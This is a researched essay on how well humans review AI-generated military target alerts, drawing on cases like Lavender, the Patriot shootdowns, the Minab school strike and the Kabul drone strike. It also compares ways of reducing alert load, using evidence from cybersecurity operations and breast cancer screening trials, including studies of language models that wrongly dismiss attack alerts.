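The rarity effect has the strongest evidence outside the laboratory, because researchers have found it in people who search images for a living. The decline in watchfulness also began as a problem among trained military observers, and it may be very general. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment in which jumping spiders detected 57 percent of targets at first and 40 percent some minutes later.

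This decline may be smaller in real work. In experiments where people watched 6 to 36 sources, their performance declined little or not at all over several hours, although they missed many signals throughout. In other experiments, performance stayed stable once people had practised a task for several hundred trials and could do it almost automatically. An analyst who recognises a familiar ship at a glance might stay accurate for longer than one who must work out what each shape is. Practice wouldn't help much with a new type of launcher, which nobody has practised recognising.

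The evidence on false alarms and wrong advice is harder to apply to military analysts. Dixon's students had only a bonus at stake, and the cadets who judged aircraft knew that nobody would die if they were wrong. An analyst could reject more alerts for fear of killing civilians, or accept more for fear of failing to stop a missile launch.

The cadets also had to give their own answer before they saw any advice, while a Maven user sees the yellow box first. People who have already committed to an answer are probably less likely to change it, so the experiment may underestimate how often reviewers accept a wrong label.

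Feedback may be the most important difference between Dixon's experiment and real alert review. In the experiment, the screen flashed green or red after every trial to show the student whether the answer was right. A reviewer who dismisses a real launcher usually hears nothing more about it, so one who has become too strict about accepting alerts could stay that way for months.

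## What do cases from real operations show about hurried review?

Real operations sometimes reveal reviewers' mistakes, but these are nearly always false alarms that reviewers accepted, because a wrecked building or aircraft leads to an inquiry and a wrongly dismissed launcher does not. The public cases can therefore show how people come to accept false alarms, but they contain almost nothing about the real threats that hurried reviewers dismiss.

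A useful account of each case covers what the machine supplied, what people checked and for how long, what went wrong, and whether anyone can show that alert volume caused it.

### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

The officer quoted in Manson's book was describing how it felt to agree with Maven's conclusions "in a rapid staccato". Kraus takes this as a sign that the software lets people play a smaller part in targeting. General Chris Donahue, who led the 18th Airborne Corps when it began helping Ukraine, agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system and added that "all this stuff will become automated" in the end.

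The quotation answers only the first of the four questions, and vaguely. The machine supplied "conclusions", which could mean labels on vehicles or proposals for targets. Kraus gives no review times or error counts, and he doesn't link the officer's clicks to any wrongful strike.

Three acceptances in a row are weak evidence of carelessness. The ideal reviewer in the earlier example, whose alerts were 90 percent real, would accept three alerts in a row about 83 percent of the time. Even the reviewer in the desert example, who accepted only 19 of 50 alerts, would do so about one time in 18, or several times in a long shift.

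### Twenty seconds per person: Lavender

The Israeli military used a system called Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, a news site run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published *‘Lavender’*, based on Yuval Abraham's interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and marked as many as 37,000 of them as suspected militants.

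One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mostly to make sure the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their fighting wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But this check could not catch a man who had been wrongly marked, even if the officer had spent ten minutes confirming his sex.

According to the officers, the military approved wide use of the system after staff checked a random sample of several hundred marked people and found that about 90 percent were linked to Hamas. If that precision held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. The precision may not have held, since lowering a threshold usually lowers precision, and the officers said they attacked people with lower ratings on days when targets ran short. They also said that superiors shouted at them for more targets, and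 that the military dropped its usual assessment of whom a strike had killed when the target was a junior suspect, which removed a way of finding errors.

The volume of alerts does not seem to explain the 20-second reviews. The same officer said he handled dozens of targets a day, and 60 targets at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes. Twenty reviewers could have spent five minutes on each of the 37,000 people in about 19 eight-hour shifts. The officers had other work, but by their own account they rushed largely because of the demand for targets and because they were allowed to accept the system's output without asking how it was produced.

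The Israeli military rejected this account. It told +972 and *The Guardian* that it doesn't use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The two sides disagree about what the software is, but they may disagree less about the checks, since the military was describing its rules and the officers were describing what they did in practice. Logs of the 20-second reviews could settle how targets were checked, but the military hasn't released any.

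### One minute and one symbol: the Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot air-defence system, used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, has software that tracks and classifies objects in the air and, in automatic mode, fires at them. On the night of 22 March, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot whose F/A-18 the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

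In 2004, the UK Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry on the Tornado. The Patriot crew saw a symbol on their screen for an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They sent the aircraft an electronic request to identify itself and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

The board found several causes. The software's definition of an anti-radiation missile was generic and broad enough to fit the Tornado's flight path. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of other air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified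 the aircraft as its path changed.

The last finding is the best evidence in these cases that hurry itself mattered. However, the crew were responding to a single alarm, which indicated that they were about to die, rather than working through a long queue.

Volume did matter across the whole force. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the coalition had about 60 Patriot units and flew 41,000 sorties. Multiplying the two gives roughly 2.5 million possible encounters between a battery and a friendly aircraft, so even a tiny chance of error in each could produce a shootdown. Real threats were extremely rare, and Patriots engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the whole war. Yet the task force found that the system ran largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust it, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks.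 The task force recommended giving operators more control.

John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the service's response, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that earlier tests had exposed the Patriot's problem with false and misclassified tracks. According to Kraus, a member of the Maven team who saw a friendly-fire incident in 2011 later told Manson that "[a]n algorithm would never have taken that shot" and that a machine can't be worse than a human. The Patriot is a counterexample to the second claim, though its software in 2003 worked by fixed rules and had little in common with Maven's trained models.

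### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), found that the strike was the deadliest US targeting error of the century for children.

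The reported death toll has fallen since March. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, 2026) gave Iranian state media's figure, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cited one that Iranian authorities had given to reporters. Minab's prosecutor published a lower count on 9 April, which a UN fact-finding mission later used, according to a Vietnamese report, Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công*. The Spanish news agency EFE gave a breakdown in late November, in ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026).

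| Origin of the figure | Dead | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, March | At least 168 children and 14 teachers | Cohen and colleagues |
| Iranian authorities, March | At least 175 people | Human Rights Watch |
| Minab prosecutor, April | 156 people, including 120 pupils | Báo Gia Lai |
| Bloomberg, September | More than 150 people, including at least 123 children | Los Angeles Times |
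| EFE, November | 120 pupils, 26 school staff, 9 parents and a clinic worker | ABC Color |

EFE's breakdown adds up to the prosecutor's 156. The number 168 may have changed meaning, because Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab* gives it as the early total for everyone killed, not for children alone. The US government has published no count. Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* quoted a journalist who said in March that only sources tied to the Iranian government had confirmed the toll, and who asked what 65 boys would be doing in a girls' school. According to EFE, the school taught both boys and girls, though many reports call it a girls' school, and 73 of the 120 dead pupils were boys. Human Rights Watch matched some of the names on lists of the dead to labels on body bags and caskets.

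### How the school stayed on a list of military sites

The building had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Cohen and colleagues report that satellite images from 2013 show a single site, while those from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school. By 2018, according to the Los Angeles Times, the school had brightly painted walls and a soccer pitch. An image from December 2025, less than three months before the strike, shows dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

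Sources briefed on the military's preliminary findings told Cohen and colleagues that CENTCOM created the target coordinates from outdated information supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service. The New York Times (2026) reported, as a partial explanation, that Iran's navy had never been one of the DIA's top priorities. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but, according to Bloomberg, recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database.

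The outdated record is the best-supported part of the story. Officials described it to several news organisations, and commercially available satellite images show that the site had changed. The record also limits how much of the error hurried review can explain, because the military had almost a decade to correct it, including nearly seven years after an analyst wrote down what was wrong with it. Most of that time passed before anyone was planning this campaign.

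The final checks were hurried, though. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming first day shortened the time for finalising targets. Preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past conflicts, and Maven condensed much of that work into several minutes. Those minutes cover making the lists, including judging whether targets fit the operation's aims, and are not a review time for the school. A target can fit those aims even when the record of what it is is wrong. Nobody has published how long any person looked at the Minab site.

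The Pentagon had teams that mapped the civilians around proposed targets, and their review had become routine in recent years, though not mandatory. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut these teams by about 90 percent, and CENTCOM's went from ten people to one. Officials said that no team member reviewed the school, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided not to involve the teams. One person checking 1,000 targets in an eight-hour shift would have had 29 seconds for each. Ten people sharing the work would have had almost five minutes for each, enough to look at a recent image and perhaps notice a playground. Bloomberg says it is unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the site.

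Wes Bryant, who advised the Pentagon on targeting and civilian harm until 2025, told The Intercept (2026) that the strike was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". Human Rights Watch explains that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. A self-imposed deadline is a poor excuse for skipping a feasible check.

### What AI had to do with it

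According to the account given to Bloomberg, the school went into Maven with other potential targets, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. No official has described a computer-vision model marking the school as a military object. A platform that ranks targets by their importance to the operation could rank them correctly and still recommend a school, because the mistake was in the record it started from.

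Officials have described AI's role in two ways. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that in March officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and blamed "human error in wartime". Klare judged in May that AI's role was unclear. In September officials told Bloomberg that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. Bloomberg could not establish why the staff expected this.

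These accounts are compatible. The software may have worked as designed while people relied on it for a check it didn't perform. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 target records are out of date. If the software catches nine of them, staff who use only unflagged records will strike one wrong site. If it doesn't look for outdated records, they will strike all ten. An unflagged record looks the same on the screen in both cases, so staff can't tell which kind of software they have. In Wickens and Clegg's terms, this misplaced reliance would be complacency, not automation bias.

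Palantir told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. But after the strike it added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the new functions had already caught some anomalies. That is encouraging, but without knowing how many flags were false, it is hard to tell whether the functions help reviewers or just give them more alerts to check.

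The pace of the campaign doesn't show that AI made an error, or even that reviewers had too many alerts. Air forces have struck the wrong buildings because of outdated records in much slower campaigns. The officials named urgency as one of several causes, and they can judge this better than outsiders can. But they spoke anonymously about an unpublished investigation and gave no figures for how many targets each person had to review.

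### Where the investigation stands

In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside CENTCOM. According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April and CENTCOM has held it since. Testifying to the House in May, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, linked the damage to a US attack. He also told the Senate that there was one active investigation of civilian casualties "from the 13,629 munitions" (Hernandez, 2026, *US military still probing deadly attack on Iranian girls' school*).

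The number of investigations depends on how often the military looked for errors as well as how often it made them, so Cooper's numbers don't give an error rate of one in 13,629. *The New York Times* had verified damage to 22 schools, and Cooper said that the Pentagon had not investigated those claims.

In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to attribute the strike to the United States and to consider it a war crime. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman replied that the UN's Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that officials wanted to delay the report until after the elections at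 the earliest. As of 27 November, after the elections, the Pentagon's report was still unpublished and the United States had not formally accepted responsibility.

### Human control, and the strike that supporters of AI cite

During the campaign, Cooper said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, while AI could reduce work that had taken hours or days to seconds (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). Nothing known about Minab contradicts this, since by every account people approved that strike. Final human approval is evidently not enough to catch an error made at the start.

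The statement also goes beyond what US policy requires. Manson told Hendrix that the policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which she thinks implies something closer to supervision. When she studied the Maven Smart System in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points in their decision process that involved a person. The software was replacing people at three of them, and at another the person was becoming a supervisor. The person who makes the final decision therefore relies more on work done by software.

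Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, makes the best argument for combining people and machines. He told a conference covered by Breaking Defense that both make mistakes when working alone, and that he wants each to compensate for the other. Machines would process data quickly, and people would supply context and legal judgement. This could work well for an error like the one at Minab, because software could compare thousands of old target records with recent images every week, which is tedious for people. But a person and a platform that rely on the same outdated record will make the same mistake.

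Supporters of AI often point to the US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021, which killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military did not use Maven for the strike. According to Kraus, Google left the project after its employees protested, and a member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at the company had not delayed the use of AI on drone video.

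The August 2021 drone strike in Kabul is good evidence that people can make a terrible mistake without AI or a flood of alerts. Operators followed one white car for about eight hours and misread an aid worker's errands as preparations for a bombing. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed confirmation bias and poor communication, among other errors. Once people believed the car belonged to Islamic State, more hours of video gave them more to interpret in line with that belief.

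It is much less certain that Maven would have saved the victims. Its models label objects, and "car" and "person" would both have been correct labels, but the fatal mistake was about who the driver was. But Said found that the video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, and a model that reliably marked people might have drawn someone's attention to the child in time. One Google engineer who had opposed the company's work on Maven complained to Manson that people always say AI will save lives but "don't really specify how". Warning of a child in the last two minutes would be one specific way, and the military could test it on old drone video.

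### What the cases show together

Errors got through after 20 seconds, after one minute and after eight hours of review. Longer review would probably have saved the Tornado, but in most of these cases the check people made could not have exposed the error. Confirming that a target was male did not show whether he was a fighter. Silence from an aircraft was consistent with either an enemy missile or a friendly jet with broken equipment. Reviewers could not tell from the label in Maven that it was out of date.

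None of the cases establishes that a high volume of alerts caused a wrongful strike. The Patriot crew faced a single alarm, and the operators in Kabul watched a single car. Lavender's reviewers described pressure to produce targets, which is different from having more alerts than they could review. Minab comes closest, because officials say the size of the first day's attack shortened the checks, but the crucial error had been made years earlier.

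The cases also can't show whether quick reviews are worse than slow ones, because nobody outside the military knows about the reviews that went well. If records showed that someone approved the school as a target in 30 seconds, but also spent 30 seconds on each of 999 correct targets, the time alone would explain little. Investigators would need to compare error rates for quick and slow reviews of similar targets, and to know how much other work was waiting during each review. To learn about wrongful dismissals, they would also need to follow up a sample of what reviewers rejected.

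The military may already hold much of this information. Manson said people had told her the software tags every piece of data so that others can trace it later. She argued that the military would have to disclose how long it spends on each decision and how many sources it uses to vet each target. The House's draft defence bill would give its Armed Services Committee the Minab report within 30 days of completion, but in October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

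## Which ways of reducing the load work, and what do they cost?

Raising the threshold is the quickest way to shorten an alert queue, but it removes real objects along with false alarms. A command can also merge alerts, restrict them to certain places or objects, require a second source, rank them, or let other software dismiss some. Each of these methods also misses real objects, but in a different way. The best public measurements of such misses come from breast cancer screening and from security operations centres, where analysts watch an organisation's computer network for signs of attack.

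Like a busy headquarters, security centres receive many alerts, often tens of thousands a day according to *CORTEX* (2025), a paper on automating their work. The share of false alarms is less certain. *CORTEX* cites *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) for rates approaching 99 percent and industry reports for rates of 40 to 45 percent.

### Merging detections and linking evidence

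To merge detections in video, tracking software predicts where a truck will be in the next frame and links it to the nearest detection there. If the truck disappears behind a building and reappears, the software may start a second track and raise a second alert, which wastes a few seconds. Joining two passing trucks into one track is worse, because a reviewer who dismisses the first truck also dismisses the second without looking at it.

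Merging alerts also makes each review decision matter more, because it covers several detections. If software groups a column of nine fuel trucks and one missile launcher into one alert, a reviewer who looks closely at two vehicles chosen at random has an 80 percent chance of seeing only fuel trucks.

In cyber security, *Carbon Filter* (2024) describes software that groups alerts by how the suspicious program was started, such as the command used, so analysts don't have to review thousands of near-copies of a known false alarm. Its developers report a six-fold improvement in signal-to-noise ratio, based on tens of millions of alerts from customers. The same improvement in the earlier launcher example would raise precision from 0.9 percent to about 5 percent. But the software could group an attack with harmless alerts if the attack starts the way a routine program does, and a similar military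 system could make the same mistake with a launcher that looks like a fuel truck.

Software can also link different kinds of evidence about the same thing. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, tested this on a simulated company network modelled on Google's published designs, measuring the share of attacks analysts would find if they tolerated ten false alarms a day. Linking people, devices and programs raised that share from 62 to 81 percent for attacks that left traces in several systems, but made little difference for attacks visible in only one (63 against 66 percent).

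The military equivalent would be to connect a radar detection, a radio intercept and a drone picture of one truck. This works only if the software recognises that all three concern the same truck. When Canale removed the list of which device belonged to whom, one of the linking methods produced 64 percent more false alarms. The simulation also recorded every system perfectly, so Canale treats the positive results as best cases. On one real set of login records, the methods found the intruders only once without exceeding the limit on false alarms.

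### Limiting alerts to chosen places and objects

A command can show reviewers only certain areas or certain classes of object. In the earlier example, searching 10,000 tiles instead of a million raised precision from 0.9 percent to about 48 percent, as long as the intelligence about where to look was right.

Canale's experiment tested how well such a filter works when the expectations behind it are wrong. Security teams tune their detection rules by adding exceptions for routine activity that keeps triggering them. The tuned rules found 85 percent of attacks of the types that existed when the rules were tuned, but only 22 percent of attacks of ten types written afterwards. For a system that combined evidence from the tuned rules, the detection rate fell from 97 to 30 percent. A military filter based on last year's launchers and hiding places could fail in the same way, and an enemy who works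 out where the filter applies has a reason to move.

Filtering by class can also hide signs of civilians. If the screen shows only launchers, the reviewer doesn't see the model's marks on the buses parked beside a launcher. A filter meant to speed up the search for targets should therefore keep any class that suggests civilians are nearby.

### Requiring a second source

Requiring both a camera and a radar to mark the same tile cut the false alarms in the launcher example from about 10,000 to 100, but it also caused nine more launchers to be missed. That calculation assumed the two models' mistakes were unrelated. If the second model also marked half of the empty tiles that the first marked by mistake, about 5,000 false alarms would remain, and precision would be below 2 percent rather than 45 percent.

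A second model on the same pictures is cheaper than a second sensor, but it is more likely to share the first model's mistakes. If both models learned from the same desert images, both may miss a tank in snow. If the people who labelled the training images overlooked launchers under trees, both models learned to treat those launchers as background. Their agreement then adds little evidence, though a reviewer may take it as confirmation.

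Canale found a clear case of this in software that detects malicious files. A neural network that read files' raw bytes wrongly sent 0.09 percent of harmless files for closer inspection when they were built with familiar tools, but 29.9 percent when they were built with a set of tools missing from the training data. A second network, which could read longer files, failed on the same unfamiliar files. A model based on the files' structure still caught 99.2 percent of malware and kept its false alarms low. This suggests that a command looking for a second opinion should choose a model that uses different evidence, and worry less about whether it comes from a different company.

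Pointing a real second sensor at a target takes time. If a radar satellite passes three hours after the drone, a missile truck may have left, so its absence from the radar image would not prove the first detection wrong. The delay can still be worth accepting for positive identification, where Whitworth wants several overlapping sources.

A headquarters could also use a scarce sensor, such as a drone, to check the highest-scoring alerts that its reviewers had dismissed. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial of a similar approach in medicine. Researchers took women whose mammograms (breast X-rays) radiologists had cleared, selected the 6.9 percent with the highest AI scores, and randomly assigned those who agreed to take part to receive an MRI scan or not. Checking dismissed alerts would add work, but it could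 recover misses, which most of the methods here cannot do.

### Ranking alerts and reviewing the top

Suppose a command receives 10,000 alerts, of which 200 are real, and its staff can review 1,000. If they choose at random, they will review about 20 real ones. If software ranks the alerts and puts 80 percent of the real ones in the top tenth, they can review that tenth and see 160, leaving 40 unreviewed. Real alerts will also make up 16 percent of their queue instead of 2 percent, which should weaken the tendency to miss rare objects.

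Whether 80 percent is realistic depends on what the software uses to rank. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five clues to whether a security alert is real:

- the severity level of the rule that raised it
- how many alerts hit the same machine or user within a short time
- how many different kinds of alert those were
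- how rare that kind of alert is
- whether it recurs on a regular schedule, as alerts from harmless automatic tasks often do

Each ranking's score is its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen real alert ranks above a randomly chosen false one. Random ordering would score about 0.5. Across eight sets of alerts, ranking by severity alone averaged 0.72, and ranking by a weighted combination of all five clues averaged 0.92.

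If the scores of real and false alerts follow bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a d′ of about 2, the same as the neutral reviewer's in the earlier examples. The next table shows the result of applying these averages to the 10,000 alerts.

| How staff choose 1,000 of 10,000 alerts | Real alerts reviewed | Real alerts unseen |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 180 |
| Ranking with an AUROC of 0.72 | About 63 | About 137 |
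| Ranking with an AUROC of 0.92 | About 148 | About 52 |
| Ranking that puts 80 percent in the top tenth | 160 | 40 |

So 80 percent is optimistic but not absurd. Uetz and colleagues used data from one company network and four test networks, and results on a battlefield could be much worse. The comparison with ranking by severity is still useful, because a headquarters that ranks launchers above trucks and trucks above cars is doing something similar.

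Ranking works less well when the number of false alarms grows and the staff does not. If the 200 real alerts were among 100,000 alerts instead of 10,000, the ranking with an AUROC of 0.92 would place only about 72 of them in the top 1,000. Canale reports a similar fall in the simulation, where the share of attacks found within ten false alarms a day dropped from 62 to 32 percent with ten times as many people and ten times as much traffic, even though the computers kept up easily.

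A ranking can also look better in tests than it really is if the tests include only cases that people have already found. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial program that gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the newer one gave it to 93 percent. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45 percent of interval cancers, which doctors diagnosed between screenings. Testing a military ranking only on launchers that analysts once spotted would overstate its performance in the same way, and the launchers most likely to fall outside the top tenth are those that people also tend to overlook.

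### A second human reader

The effect of a second reviewer depends on the rule for combining the two answers. The next table is based on the 1,000 top-ranked alerts, 160 of them real, assuming two reviewers who each have a d′ of 2 and a neutral criterion, and whose mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Real alerts accepted (of 160) | False alerts accepted (of 840) | Reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|
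| One reviewer | 135 | 133 | 1,000 |
| Both must accept | 113 | 21 | About 1,270 |
| Either may accept | 156 | 245 | About 1,730 |

There are fewer than 2,000 reviews because the second reviewer can skip alerts that the first has already settled. Requiring both reviewers to accept an alert suits a decision to attack, while requiring only one to accept suits a decision to warn. But if staff have time for only 1,000 reviews in total, each second review leaves an alert further down the list unreviewed.

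Having a human check a machine's alerts has the same effect as requiring two reviewers to accept each alert. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) illustrates this with a mathematical model of a security centre, not measurements. When analysts check all alerts instead of 12 percent, the false-alarm probability falls from 0.126 to 0.007. The detection probability also falls, from 0.971 to 0.885, because the model assumes that analysts recognise only 90 percent of the real attacks they see.

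### What the MASAI trial measured

Sweden's screening programme normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could be used to select which ones need a second reader. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading supported by AI. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

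*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the trial's final results in January. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, presents them alongside the trial's earlier results.

| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
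| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (the medical term for recall) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44.2% lower | Baseline |

*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90 percent of examinations went to a single reader. That works out to 1.1 readings per examination instead of 2, a cut of 45 percent, and the actual saving was almost exactly that.

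The breast screening trial showed that AI-supported reading was not more than 20 percent worse on missed cancers, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but it didn't establish that it was better. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "Fewer missed cancer cases", with 82 interval cancers with AI support against 93 without, but the trial's margin of error allows for anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more.

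Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Without AI, most of the additional cancers would therefore have been found at a later screening, or perhaps never. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure deaths or overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have caused harm). MASAI also can't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from the effect of marking suspicious areas, because radiologists in the AI group had both.

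Even with those limits, this is far stronger evidence than anything public about military triage. Other screening programmes had similar results. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that using AI in Denmark's national programme coincided with a third less reading and more cancers found, and that a German study of 463,094 women also found more cancers with AI. But *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published up to 2025, warns that accuracy varies too much between settings to assume a new programme will match the average.

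MASAI's real cancers were about as rare among mammograms as launchers were among the alerts in the earlier example. In other ways, a screening clinic is a much easier place to use AI:

- In MASAI a radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial supports dropping a second reader in low-risk cases, not letting software decide what nobody sees. Maven exists because people can't look at everything even once.
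- Tumours don't disguise themselves in response to software. An army that learns what earns a low score can try to make its launchers look that way.
- The researchers could follow the women for two years and count the cancers that screening had missed. A headquarters may never learn what was in a truck it dismissed.
- A woman who gets a false alarm goes through more tests, which can correct the mistake. A missile strike on the wrong vehicle can't be undone.

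### Hiding the machine's label

Reviewers who see the model's label first may accept it too readily. A command could show them the spot on the image, ask what they see, and reveal the label and score only after they answer.

In a review, Sánchez found that doctors' accuracy fell sharply when AI suggestions were wrong, and that erroneous advice misled even physicians trained in how AI works. Sánchez favours forming an opinion before consulting the software, but presents this as a framework that still needs testing.

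ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish breast cancer screening study, came close to testing the effect of hiding the AI result from reviewers. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI result. If the AI score was high enough, the examination went to a group discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. Three independent readings worked better than conventional reading, but both the added third reader and the hidden AI result contributed to the improvement.

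Independent judgement takes more work. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that using AI as an extra reader in the GEMINI study helped find more cancers but increased workload by 6 percent and recalls for further tests by 11.3 percent. In modelled scenarios where AI replaced the second reader in some cases, workload fell by 44 percent with one cancer missed, or by 37 percent with none missed.

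Military software can hide a label more easily than it can hide that it raised an alert. If the queue contains only images a model marked, the reviewer already knows the model's answer. Mixing in unmarked images would make the reviewer's judgement more independent, but reviewers would spend time on images the software had cleared. The extra effort is probably easiest to justify just before a nomination, when few alerts are left and a wrong acceptance does the most harm.

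Judging first may also protect skills. Sánchez describes a study of doctors who began using AI routinely in colonoscopies. Their detection rate for precancerous growths in examinations without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study compared periods before and after the AI arrived, so something else may have caused the drop. The risk of losing skills still matters for analysts who might lose access to their software in a war.

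### Letting a language model dismiss alerts

Language models can group related alerts, summarise a group for a person, or dismiss alerts outright. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of this research, describes how 45 analysts at one centre used GPT-4 over ten months. Of their 3,090 queries, 31 percent were about understanding computer commands and 22 percent about writing or editing text. The survey also covers a trial in which 149 novices worked about 26 percent faster with Microsoft's security assistant, but Microsoft ran the trial itself and nobody has independently repeated it.

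Letting a model dismiss alerts could save much more work than having it explain them. In Canale's simulation, Google's Gemini models cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3. But of the 39 attacks that earlier stages had caught, the stronger model dismissed every alert for 12 (31 percent) and the weaker one did so for 17 (44 percent). A manager who saw only the shorter queue would think the system was working well, because the queue wouldn't show the missed attacks.

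*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) found even larger losses when the model had to gather its own evidence. GPT-4.1 received 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from a staged attack, and searched the network's records using five different methods. The simplest method did best, but it still dismissed 40.4 percent of the attack alerts.

Their records of each investigation show two reasons for the mistakes. First, the model often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless, although a search can also return nothing because it looked in the wrong place. With one method, the model dismissed 98.6 percent of attack alerts when its searches returned nothing, compared with 30.3 percent when they returned something. Second, asking the model to check its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One form of self-review corrected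 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

Running several methods and comparing their answers would have helped less than one might hope, because all five missed the same 26 attack alerts. Based on each method's error rate, all five would have missed only about nine of the same alerts if their mistakes had been unrelated. They used the same underlying model, so they tended to miss some of the same attacks.

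Newer models may do better. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026), a study with co-authors from Canada's defence research agency, compared 11 models and found that recent ones such as GPT-5 clearly outperformed older ones, especially on complex tasks. Canale's stronger model missed fewer attacks than the weaker one, but it still missed nearly a third, which is a very large loss in exchange for fewer alerts.

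### Limiting what the language model may decide

Both research teams lost fewer attacks when they gave the model less authority. Canale added fixed rules that sent the most suspicious alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when it reported high confidence. Earlier stages of this system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those 127 would reach analysts whatever the model concluded. The model dismissed none of the other 25, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new simulated periods, however, it dismissed four attacks.

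Much of this safety came from duplicate alerts. The model closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks, but at least one other alert for each attack stayed open. Perfect merging would have removed those spare alerts, so a command that merges aggressively should be more reluctant to let software dismiss the alerts that remain.

Tsegai and colleagues instead split the work among four AI agents. One proposes a decision, another challenges it without seeing the reasoning behind it, a third judges between them, and a fourth runs the searches. The judge may dismiss an alert only if there is positive evidence that it is harmless or if the search has been thorough. This design missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. Since 18 percent of the alerts were real, it passed on very few false ones.

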